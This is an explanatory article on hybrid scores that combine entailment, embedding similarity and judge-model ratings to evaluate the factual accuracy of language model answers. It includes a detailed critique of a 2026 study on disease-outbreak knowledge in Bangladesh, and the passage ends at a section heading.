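# Hybrid factual scores: combining entailment, reference similarity and judge ratings to evaluate language model answers

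## What a hybrid factual score is and why people build one

A hybrid factual score is a single number for the factual quality of a language model's answer. It combines several measurements, usually three. An entailment model tests whether a trusted text, called the reference, supports the answer. An embedding model measures how similar the answer is to the reference, and a second language model rates the answer's accuracy. The reference can be an ideal answer that somebody wrote in advance or a passage from a source such as a health agency's report.

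People build these scores because checking answers by hand is slow and expensive, and no single automatic metric has proved good enough to replace it. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) advises developers to track several metrics side by side for that reason. A hybrid score adds such metrics together. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (Hasan, 2026) used one, the Hybrid Factual Score, to compare four models' answers about disease outbreaks in Bangladesh.

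### Accuracy and faithfulness

"Factual" can mean two things here. An answer is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with a given text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where an answer can be one but not the other. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London and is asked where he lives. If it replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, it is factually accurate but contradicts the passage. The reply "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage but factually inaccurate, because Holmes never existed.

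Researchers use the word "hallucination" for both failures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into factuality hallucination (conflict with world knowledge) and faithfulness hallucination (conflict with the instructions, the examples supplied or the model's own earlier text). *HalluLens* (2025) reserves the word for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treats factuality separately.

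The most useful definitions of faithfulness and factual correctness for scoring come from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026). An answer fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual-correctness criterion only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail, such as a date, name or number, is false. The two criteria usually agree. A bare correct answer passes both, while a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail added, fails both. They differ on a correct answer with a *true* detail that is missing from the reference. For example, if the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and the reference is "Jon Fosse", the answer "Jon Fosse, a Norwegian writer" is factually correct but unfaithful.

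This is common. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, 76.9% contained something the article did not support, presumably because the journalists knew more than they had put in the article. When models of the time added outside material, over 90% of it was wrong. But in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) studied the same kind of system and found that much of the unsupported content was true. So how much an unsupported claim counts against an answer depends on which person or model wrote it. In the test by Valjakka and colleagues, an entailment model that applied the strict criterion flagged 155 of the 166 Llama-3-8B answers that a human annotator had passed as correct.

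### The three components

The entailment component estimates whether the reference supports the answer. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In a factual score, the reference is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis, and the score usually uses the probability of entailment. Rudd and colleagues illustrate this with a reference about the Apollo 11 Moon landing. An answer that has the astronauts landing on Mars should be classified as a contradiction, a correct paraphrase as entailment, and a remark about airline safety as neutral.

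Reference similarity compares embeddings of the answer and the reference. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow in space, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the texts are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This gives a rough measure of whether the answer covers the same content as the reference. Rudd and colleagues expect the correct Apollo paraphrase to be closer to the reference than the Mars version is, though they add that similarity does not measure accuracy directly.

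The third component is a judge model, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) includes a typical prompt. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gets the user's question, the answer and a scale on which 10 means completely correct and 0 to 3 means major errors. The prompt tells it to give credit for correct answers, not to be a harsh critic, and to output only the score. Any answer that scores below 5 counts as a hallucination. The prompt includes no reference, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to grade whether the answer is true.

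Entailment and similarity both compare the answer with a text, so they tend to measure faithfulness to that text, while a judge without a reference tends to measure accuracy. A hybrid score adds the two kinds of evidence together, so readers cannot tell from the total how much each contributed.

### The weighted sum

The adding itself is simple. In its general form, with three components, the score is

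S = w₁·n₁ + w₂·n₂ + w₃·n₃

Each n is a component rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the designer gives it. The weights sum to 1, so S also stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose an answer copies the reference almost word for word but gets a year wrong. Say the entailment probability is 0.10, the similarity is 0.95, and the judge gives 7 out of 10, which rescales to 0.70. With Hasan's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.05 + 0.285 + 0.14 = 0.475. With equal weights it is about 0.58, so changing the weights alone moves the score by about 0.1. The high similarity also hides much of the error in both versions, which is a risk with any average.

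### Ranking models and flagging answers

An evaluator can average a hybrid score over many answers to rank models, or use the score for a single answer to decide whether to flag that answer as wrong. A score that works for one of these purposes may not work for the other.

Random errors average out over many questions, but errors concentrated on one model can change the ranking. If a scorer gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random, and two models answer 80% and 70% of questions correctly, it will pass about 62% of the first model's answers and 58% of the second's. With enough questions the better model still comes out ahead, though the scorer is too unreliable to judge a single answer. A far more careful scorer can get the order wrong, even if its only fault is that it sometimes fails correct answers written in one model's wordy style. Suppose two models answer 100 questions each and get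 72 and 70 right, and the scorer wrongly fails five of the better model's correct answers. It has judged 195 of the 200 answers correctly, but it ranks the better model lower, 67 to 70.

A public leaderboard can rank models with a detector that is often wrong about individual summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard by the company Vectara that ranks more than 130 models with a small detection model. On single summaries from four human-labelled datasets, that detector's balanced accuracy averages about 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

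To check a score used for ranking, researchers usually compute its correlation with human judgments, which ranges from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no relation. Pearson's correlation compares values, and Spearman's compares ranks. Kendall's tau is the easiest to work out by hand. It is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, four models make six pairs, so if the score reverses one pair, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

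Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both jobs on the same material. They had five judge models decide 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. On single contests the judges agreed poorly with the voters: the median kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22. Yet two of the five ranked the nine competing systems almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.89, which amounts to 2 reversed pairs out of 36. Another judge managed only 0.17, or 15 reversed pairs. (The votes record what users preferred, which need not be what was accurate, but averaging works the same way for both.)

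A high correlation can also make a scorer look better than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to reach with a large and varied set of systems, because weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the evaluators that do best on single answers do not reliably rank systems best.

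The usual measure of how well a score flags wrong answers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. If two wrong answers score 0.30 and 0.55, and three right answers score 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80, there are six wrong–right pairs. The wrong answer has the lower score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

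Anyone using the score also has to pick a threshold below which answers are flagged. In that example, a threshold of 0.60 catches both wrong answers but also flags one of the three right ones. The share of right answers that get flagged is the false positive rate, here 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 reduces the false positive rate to zero but misses one of the two wrong answers. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't measure how well a detector does at any one of them. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines this gap.

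A high false positive rate can make a detector useless. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built an equal-weight mix of three scores, from embeddings, an NLI model and word-level matching, and set the threshold to catch 95% of the wrong answers in HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT errors. At that threshold, the mix also flagged every correct answer. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the judge would flag 67 wrong answers and 63 correct ones, while the mix would flag 95 wrong answers and all 900 correct ones.

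### From word overlap to combination

Automatic scoring of text began with counting shared words. BLEU (2002), made for translation, and ROUGE (2004), made for summaries, measure how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference. Rudd and colleagues note that, in the Apollo example, the Mars answer would get a deceptively high ROUGE score because it repeats most of the reference's phrases, and the correct paraphrase would score lower because it says "moon rocks" where the reference has "lunar samples".

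To handle paraphrase, BERTScore (2020) matches words by the similarity of their embeddings, so "moon" can count towards "lunar". But Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that learned similarity often fails to separate a fluent falsehood from the truth. Maynez and colleagues had already found evidence of this in their BBC summaries, where ROUGE and BERTScore both had correlations below 0.2 with human labels of faithfulness, while an entailment model reached 0.43. The comparison was a little uneven, since the entailment model used the full article and the other two used the journalist's summary, but it helps to explain why researchers turned to NLI. However, the entailment model's correlation with factual accuracy was only 0.26.

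A system can also get the top entailment score by copying out an article's first sentence, because an article always entails its own sentences. Maynez and colleagues concluded that evaluators should pair entailment with a measure that compares the text with a reference summary, an early argument for a hybrid. A later metric, MENLI (2023), combined NLI with similarity to resist deliberately misleading changes to a text.

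Large language models then became good enough to grade answers directly. On statistics problems, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) found that BLEU and BERTScore both agreed with human scores far less than any judge model did. However, Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2024 test with 2,400 deliberately damaged answers, in which judge models overlooked the damage more than half the time on average. They also worry that the evaluation becomes circular when the judge and the answering model are similar.

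By the mid-2020s evaluators had several scoring methods, each with known faults, and averaging them was an obvious thing to try. The best early evidence that this can work comes from *TRUE* (2022), which tested twelve metrics on eleven datasets of human-labelled texts. The best single metric, an NLI model, had an average AUROC of 0.815. Averaging it with a second NLI method and a method based on generating and answering questions raised that to 0.86. The average did better because two correct scores could offset one wrong one. In the cases where the average was right but at least one of the three methods was wrong, only one was wrong 85% of the time.

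Metrics can correct each other's errors only if they fail on different answers. Sinha's three scores did not, at least on HaluEval, where each alone flagged 98% or more of the good answers, so combining them could not remove the false alarms. The metrics tested by Valjakka and colleagues did err in different directions. ROUGE mostly let wrong answers through, while strict NLI mostly flagged right ones. However, the NLI model was judging faithfulness in a test of accuracy. Averaging its score with other measurements may well reduce the false alarms, but it also changes what the score measures.

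## The Hybrid Factual Score of 2026, step by step

Hasan's study is easy to examine step by step because it combines all three components simply, using off-the-shelf models and a weighted sum with fixed weights. It also has a serious fault that Hasan discloses but that undermines some of the study's conclusions.

The study tests what GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B know about the history of COVID-19, dengue, Nipah virus and chikungunya in Bangladesh. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and OpenAI has since scheduled even GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for retirement. The results are therefore weak evidence of what current models know about these diseases. The method is still of interest because anyone can run the same three checks on newer models.

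### How Hasan built the test

Hasan started with passages about the four diseases from authoritative sources. The four models that Hasan would later test wrote a total of 100 questions from these passages. Each model then answered all 100, which gave 400 answers to score, with the passages as references.

Building a test this way takes little work, and every question comes with a text to check the answer against. The drawback is that the models being tested also write the questions. They are likely to write about whatever a passage states most plainly, which may not be what a patient or a health official would ask. A model may also do better on its own questions than on the others, which an evaluator could check by comparing each model's scores on the two groups.

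Hasan acknowledges that all the prompts were in English, which may favour models trained mostly on English text. Most people in Bangladesh speak Bengali, so the test may not reflect the answers they would get in their own language.

The passages also stay fixed as medical knowledge changes, which is a particular problem for COVID-19. Official advice on masks changed during 2020, for example, so an answer that correctly describes the later advice can contradict a passage about the earlier advice. Hasan suggests that future studies keep dated versions of their references.

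### Entailment

For the entailment component, Hasan used bart-large-mnli. Facebook's description page for the model, *bart-large-mnli*, describes it as a version of the language model BART with further training on MultiNLI, a collection of labelled sentence pairs, and presents it mainly as a tool for sorting texts by topic. The text is the premise, the hypothesis is a sentence such as "This text is about politics", and a high probability of entailment indicates that the topic fits. Checking a whole answer about dengue against a source passage is harder than sorting texts this way.

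The model labelled 246 of the 400 answers (61.5%) as neutral, 131 (32.8%) as contradiction and 23 (5.8%) as entailment. It therefore classified only 23 answers as supported by the references.

The 6% figure doesn't measure how often the models were right, because the neutral answers include any that are correct but add something the passage doesn't mention, like "a Norwegian writer" in the Jon Fosse example. They may also include answers that are false in ways the passage doesn't address.

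The contradictions are more worrying. Hasan takes them as a sign that plausible but unsupported statements are common, but the NLI model should label a merely unsupported statement as neutral. If the labels are right, about a third of the answers conflict with an authoritative source. That is far from certain, since Hasan also warns that the model may miss the finer points of epidemiology. A doctor could check the labels by reading a sample of the 131 contradictions and counting how many are real.

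### Similarity

Hasan measured similarity with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. In *all MiniLM L6 v2*, Hugging Face recommends it for sentences and short paragraphs. By default, the model reads only the first 256 word pieces (short words or parts of longer ones) of a text, roughly 200 English words, so the rest of a longer answer has no effect on its similarity.

Hasan used similarity to measure how far the four models agreed with one another, comparing all six pairs of answers to each question. No question produced high agreement, and on nearly a fifth of the questions the answers diverged substantially. All of those questions were about COVID-19, a topic on which every model also had a lower HFS. Hasan attributes this to the models learning from contradictory texts, because the guidelines kept changing and many early reports were wrong.

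That may well be true, but low similarity doesn't prove that any of the answers is wrong. If asked how Bangladesh responded to the pandemic, one model might describe the lockdowns and another the vaccination campaign, and both could be right. High similarity doesn't prove that the answers are right either, since four models can make the same mistake. Hasan accepts this second point, writing that agreement between models cannot determine correctness.

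Anyone who copies the HFS should therefore be clear about which texts the similarity component compares. Comparing the answer with the reference rewards it for covering the same material as a trusted source, whereas comparing it with other models' answers rewards it for being typical. In the second case, a model that alone gets a hard question right would lose points.

### The judges

In the study's design, the judges GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated answers 1, 3 or 5. These ratings become 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so adjacent ratings differ by half the range.

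Both judges were also among the models being evaluated. This matters because judge models tend to favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this tendency on medical questions, using a panel of models that ranked one another's answers. Every judge favoured its own model, including some whose answers were among the weakest in the panel. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Neither answer quality nor presentation order explained the bias, and it didn't depend on the judges knowing which model had written which answer.

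Suppose GPT-4 rates each of its own answers one step too high, while Gemini Pro rates them fairly. The average of the two judges' ratings rises by 0.25, and with a weight of 0.2 this raises GPT-4's HFS by 0.05. Gemini Pro could gain the same way, but Llama-3 and Mistral-7B could not, because neither is a judge. An evaluator could stop each judge from rating its own answers, but then GPT-4 and Gemini Pro would each be rated only by the other, which would be unfair if one is stricter. It is simpler to use judges that aren't among the models being evaluated.

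### The formula and the ranking

Hasan combines the three components like this:

HFS = 0.5 · NLI + 0.3 · similarity + 0.2 · judge

Hasan gives no reason for these weights. Their order is easy to defend, because entailment is the most direct check against a reference, similarity is a rougher one, and the judges may be biased. But the same argument would justify 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and changing the weights can change the result.

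The average scores were:

| Model | HFS | Lead over the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3 | 0.453 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4 | 0.409 | 0.004 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.405 | – |

The two models with downloadable weights scored higher than the two larger commercial ones. Hasan suggests that a model's training data and alignment may matter more than its size for this kind of knowledge. Llama-3's scores also varied comparatively little, and Hasan argues that a health service might prefer a predictable model to one that is better on average.

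The ranking could also come from a difference in style. When an NLI model checks answers against a short passage, a brief answer contains fewer claims that the model could mark as unsupported than a detailed one does. If GPT-4 added more background from its own knowledge, its answers would get more neutral labels even if everything it added was true. Cutting the answers to the same length and scoring them again would help separate knowledge from style.

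Hasan compared the models using an analysis of variance (ANOVA) and effect sizes. An ANOVA compares the variation between the models' averages with the variation among answers from the same model. If the first is large relative to the second, the differences between the models are unlikely to be due to chance. An effect size measures how big a difference is, often as a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

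To illustrate these tests, suppose each model's 100 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an invented but reasonable figure for scores between 0 and 1. The gap of 0.102 between Mistral-7B and Gemini Pro is then about half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect. It is also about 3.6 times the standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap of 0.004 between GPT-4 and Gemini Pro is about a seventh of the standard error, so those two are effectively tied.

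These tests can only show that the models get different scores. A score that measured only answer length could easily produce a significant ANOVA result if some models wrote longer answers than others.

### The missing judge scores

Hasan lists as a limitation that the judge scores were "synthetically generated in one experimental run due to missing evaluation files". The published results come from that run, so they use artificial numbers in place of the judges' ratings.

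Hasan adds that the overall trends remained consistent with expected behaviour. That isn't very reassuring, because whoever generates artificial ratings can easily make them fit expectations. Artificial ratings contain no information about whether GPT-4 or Gemini Pro would have rated a given answer 1 or 5.

As a result, a fifth of the HFS is not based on any judgment of the answers. If entailment and similarity stay the same, an answer's HFS is 0.2 higher with an artificial rating of 5 than with an artificial rating of 1, which is twice the gap between the best and worst models in the table.

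Averages are more robust, and the table shows roughly how much. Dividing a lead by the judge's weight of 0.2 gives the change in average judge scores that would cancel it. For GPT-4's lead over Gemini Pro, this is 0.004/0.2 = 0.02. Real judges could reverse that order by rating about five of Gemini Pro's 100 answers one step higher than the artificial ratings did. Reversing Llama-3's lead over GPT-4 would take a one-step change on about 44 answers. For GPT-4 to catch Mistral-7B, the judges would have to rate nearly all of GPT-4's answers one step higher. That is a big change, but it is possible, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Mistral-7B on most tests and was supposed to help rate its own answers.

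The artificial ratings also affect the ANOVA, in a direction that depends on how Hasan generated them. If they were random and had the same average for all four models, they added noise, which makes real differences harder to detect. If Hasan gave each model a different average to match what one would expect of it, part of the difference between the models is invented.

### Why a correlation of 0.015 doesn't show that the components are complementary

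Hasan compared the NLI contradictions with the judges' hallucination ratings and found almost no correlation (0.015). Hasan concluded that the two measures capture different aspects of the models' behaviour, so an evaluator needs both.

Artificial ratings would also produce this result. If a program generates ratings without using the answers, the ratings will be unrelated to anything in the answers, including contradictions. With 400 answers, two unrelated lists of numbers usually have a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1. The correlation of 0.015 is well inside that range, so it is also what one would expect if the file were missing.

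Even with real ratings, the argument would not work by itself. Two measurements can be uncorrelated because they measure different aspects of quality or because one is mostly noise, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem, because they also try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of their requirements to language models. Tests of the same construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, a model's score on one should predict its score on the other better than it predicts its score on a history quiz. By this standard, if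 two measures of hallucination have a correlation of zero, at least one of them probably isn't measuring hallucination.

The HFS could reasonably be defended as an index rather than a scale. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*. The items on a scale all reflect one underlying trait, so they should correlate. An index adds up separate things that together make up the concept, and these needn't be related. A stress index might count bereavement, redundancy and moving house, and it would still be useful if people who move house are no more likely than others to lose their jobs. Faithfulness to a source and accuracy about the world may likewise be separate ingredients of factual quality.

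It would be surprising if entailment scores and judge ratings were completely unrelated in this study. The reference passages come from authoritative sources, so an answer that contradicts one is usually wrong, and a competent judge should notice at least some of those errors. A correlation well below 1 would be consistent with the measures being complementary, but a correlation of zero suggests that something has failed.

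### Why a correlation of 0.906 doesn't validate the score

Hasan also found a correlation of 0.906 between the NLI scores and the HFS, and writes that it "validates the framework's construct alignment". This is a claim about construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, defines construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure, which for the HFS is factual reliability.

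But NLI is half of the HFS, so the correlation between them would be high even if NLI had nothing to do with the other components. Lertap's *Part-whole inflation*, a page from the manual of a program for analysing tests, warns that a correlation between a part and its whole can be deceptively large.

The size of the effect can be calculated. Evans (2021), in *Subscale/total correlations*, considers a questionnaire with twelve questions in three groups of four, where the answers to all the questions are unrelated. Each group's score still has a correlation with the total of the square root of 4/12, or about 0.58. In a simulation of 5,000 people, Evans got 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59 for the three groups, while the correlations between the groups were within 0.01 of zero.

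The HFS has unequal weights, so it needs a slightly more general formula. If the components are unrelated, the correlation between component i and the total is

rᵢ = wᵢσᵢ / √(w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²)

where w is a component's weight and σ is its standard deviation. If all three components have the same standard deviation, it cancels out, and the correlation for NLI is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or 0.81. For similarity it is 0.49 and for the judge 0.32. So an HFS made of three columns of random numbers would already have a correlation of 0.81 with its first column.

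If the NLI scores have a standard deviation about 1.5 times that of the other two components, the formula gives 0.906 even when the components are unrelated. That difference is plausible because NLI scores tend to fall near one extreme or the other, while similarity scores for texts on the same subject tend to cluster.

The usual correction is to leave the component out of the total before correlating the two. Evans notes that researchers routinely do this for single questions but not for groups of questions, and admits to not knowing a good reason for the difference. For the HFS, the correction means correlating NLI with 0.3 · similarity + 0.2 · judge. The published 0.906 isn't enough to calculate the result, which could be positive, zero or slightly negative depending on how widely the scores vary. If the standard deviation of the HFS is 0.50 times that of the NLI scores, the corrected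 correlation is about −0.2. If it is 0.55 times, the correlation is about zero, and if it is 0.65 times, the correlation is about 0.3.

Subtracting a component causes the same problem as adding one. *Is the Response of Human Energy Expenditure to Increased Physical Activity Additive* gives an example from physiology, where researchers often estimate the energy people spend on activity by subtracting resting energy from total energy. In its simulation, which used 100 random values for resting energy and 100 unrelated ones for the total, the resulting activity values correlated negatively with resting energy, although every number was random. Similarly, a quality score that adds a component and a risk score that subtracts it will tend to move in opposite directions, whatever the component measures.

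The HFS is mostly an NLI score. Its correlation with the NLI scores is 0.906, which squares to 0.82, so the NLI scores alone could predict 82% of the variation in the HFS. This weakens the case for a hybrid, because the other two components change the result little despite having half of the nominal weight between them.

Validating the HFS would require a measure that isn't part of it. Lertap's manual mentions using an external criterion to investigate part-whole effects. The natural criterion for the HFS would be accuracy grades from doctors who know the four diseases. If HFS scores matched these grades more closely than NLI scores alone did, that would be evidence for the hybrid.

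### What is still usable

The synthetic ratings don't affect the NLI labels or the similarities. Hasan's findings that a third of the answers got a contradiction label and that the models disagreed most about COVID-19 are as reliable as the two models that produced them. These findings also give some support to Hasan's advice to use language models for public health information only with human oversight or with access to reliable sources.

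The HFS itself can do without the judge. Dropping that component and rescaling the other two weights so that they sum to 1 gives

0.625 · NLI + 0.375 · similarity

This score is less ambitious, but every part of it depends on the answers. If it ranked the four models in the same order, the artificial ratings would no longer be a reason to doubt the ranking.

The template is also sound enough to reuse: collect trusted passages, write questions from them, and check each answer in three ways. The missing part is easy to replace because Hasan offers the data and scripts on reasonable request, and new judges could rate the 400 answers at little cost. The judges don't have to be GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and their ratings would be more credible if they came from models whose answers weren't in the test.

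## The entailment component: does the reference support the answer?

Entailment makes up half of Hasan's formula, but an entailment score can be computed in many ways. An evaluator has to decide which text is the premise, how much text to give the entailment model at once, how to pool the results, and how much credit to give an answer that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. These choices can matter as much as the weights. In Hasan's data, Gemini Pro has either the best or the worst entailment score of the four models, depending on how much credit neutral answers get.

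### From two texts to three probabilities

An NLI model takes in the premise and the hypothesis as one sequence, so it can relate any word in one to any word in the other. It produces a raw score for each of three labels, entailment, neutral and contradiction. Softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of the three exponentials. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities, usually written e, n and c, are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

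The hypothesis in an entailment test has to be a statement. "Jon Fosse" can be a good answer to a question about the Nobel Prize, but a reference can't entail a name on its own. *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts the question and the answer into a template sentence, "The answer to question X is Y", before testing for entailment.

### Which text is the premise

Factual scores usually take the reference as the premise. If the answer is the premise instead, the model tests whether the answer covers everything in the reference. Suppose the reference is "Aedes mosquitoes spread chikungunya, which causes fever and joint pain" and the answer is "Chikungunya causes fever". The reference entails the answer, but the answer doesn't entail the reference because it leaves out the mosquitoes and the joint pain. The model should therefore return "neutral" if the texts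 are swapped.

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests entailment in both directions to grade long answers about medicine, finance and law. A language model splits each answer into statements, and a second model tests each statement against the full reference answer. The share of statements that the reference entails is the answer's precision. The second model also tests each fact in the reference against the full answer, and the share that the answer entails is its recall. If the reference supports six of an answer's eight statements, and the answer covers three of the reference's five facts, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6, and their harmonic mean (F1) is 0.67. The entailment labels reached an F1 of 83.6% against the majority vote of human annotators on 1,687 pairs.

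Testing coverage makes more sense when the reference is an ideal answer than it does for Hasan's references, which are passages from World Health Organization reports and journal articles. These passages contain plenty that the question didn't ask about, and a good answer should leave it out.

### How much credit a neutral answer gets

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, tried several simple formulas for turning e, n and c into one number. The simplest, e, only rewards support. The formula −c only penalises contradiction, and e − c does both. The formula e − n − 2c also penalises neutral answers, though half as much as contradictions.

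Hasan's results show how much the choice matters, because the four models got very different mixes of labels. The table applies the formulas to each model's label shares instead of to average probabilities.

| Model | e | n | c | −c | e − c | e − n − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.38 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.99 |
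| Llama-3 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −1.23 |

Gemini Pro ranks first by e, e − c and e − n − 2c, but last by −c. It had by far the most supported answers but also the most contradicted ones. A health service that mainly wants to avoid false statements would use −c and rank it last, while one that wants answers it can trace to a source would use e and rank it first.

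Chen and Eger also tried e − n, which oddly gives a contradicted answer a higher score (0) than a neutral one (−1). GPT-4 scores higher on this formula (−0.62) than Llama-3 (−0.75), although the references contradicted more of GPT-4's answers.

If we rescale the four formulas in the table so that a contradiction gets 0 and an entailment gets 1, they differ only in the credit they give a neutral answer. That credit is 0 with e, a third with e − n − 2c, a half with e − c, and 1 with −c. With Hasan's label shares, Gemini Pro leads when the credit is below about 0.54, and Mistral-7B leads when it is higher. Above about 0.81, Gemini Pro is last.

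Hasan reports the entailment results as averages on a scale from 1 to 5, which are consistent with scoring contradiction as 1, neutral as 3 and entailment as 5. For example, GPT-4's average is 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, this scoring gives a neutral answer 0.5, the same as e − c does and just under the point at which the leader changes. Gemini Pro has the highest entailment average (2.58), and it has the lowest HFS only because of the other two components.

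Because neutral labels earn half credit, a model that answered every question with an irrelevant remark about airline safety would get 100 neutral labels and an entailment score of 0.5. That would rank it above the four real models, which score between 0.31 and 0.40. The similarity component would penalise the irrelevant answers, which is a good argument for including it.

How much credit neutral answers deserve depends on what the score is for. If it measures faithfulness, they should get none, since the reference doesn't support them. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) follows this rule and merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "not consistent". If the score measures accuracy, the credit should depend on the share of neutral answers that are true. An evaluator could check a sample by hand and, if 70% were true, give neutral answers 0.7.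 That would put Mistral-7B first in Hasan's study, narrowly ahead of Llama-3. But using one value for all four models assumes that their neutral answers are equally likely to be true, so it would be better to check a sample from each.

A better NLI model will not solve this problem, because "neutral" is the correct label for a true statement that the reference leaves out. A longer or better-chosen reference would help. So would reporting the entailed and contradicted shares separately, as *KnowMT-Bench* does, because readers can then decide how much credit to give neutral statements.

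### Long references

NLI models learn mostly from short texts. The premises in WANLI, one of the training sets in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*, average about 18 words, while the news articles in one of the paper's test sets average about 500. Many NLI models also can't process more than 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so they may not process the end of a long reference.

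One remedy is to divide the reference into sentences, test the answer against each, and keep the highest score. The maximum makes sense here because one supporting sentence is enough. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, compared this with other ways of dividing the texts, using six datasets of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%:

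| Premise | Hypothesis | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | Whole summary | 72.3% |
| Single sentences | Single sentences | 75.1% |
| Most relevant sentences, joined | Single sentences | 76.1% |
| Whole article | Single sentences | 76.4% |

Splitting the summary helped more than splitting the article. Splitting sentences further, into short phrases that each state one fact, gave no additional gain. The scoring formula mattered about as much as the splitting. With single sentences on both sides, e − c reached only 69.0%, compared with 75.1% for e. These results come from one NLI model, and Glover and colleagues warn that some others do considerably worse with long premises.

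A reference may also consist of several passages, only some of which are relevant. Sankararaman and colleagues first use a small ranking model to select the passages relevant to the question, then run NLI on those. One version keeps the top passages until they account for 90% of the total relevance, which usually leaves about three or four.

They then tried three ways of pooling the scores from the selected passages. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage, the maximum gave an AUROC of 0.81, a weighted average 0.25 and the minimum 0.23. The minimum does badly because it is high only when every passage supports the answer, including any irrelevant ones that got through the selection. But irrelevant passages should only push the AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.23 means that wrong answers usually got better scores than right ones. The wrong answers came from a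 different collection, HaluEval, so a difference in style may be part of the reason. On HaluBench, which includes questions from finance and medicine, the choice mattered much less, with all three methods between 0.64 and 0.71.

Taking the maximum also has a weakness, because every extra passage is another chance for a false match. If the model mistakes an irrelevant passage for support 2% of the time, an unsupported claim has an 18% chance of passing with ten such passages and an 87% chance with a hundred. Selecting the evidence first reduces this risk.

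### Answers that make several claims

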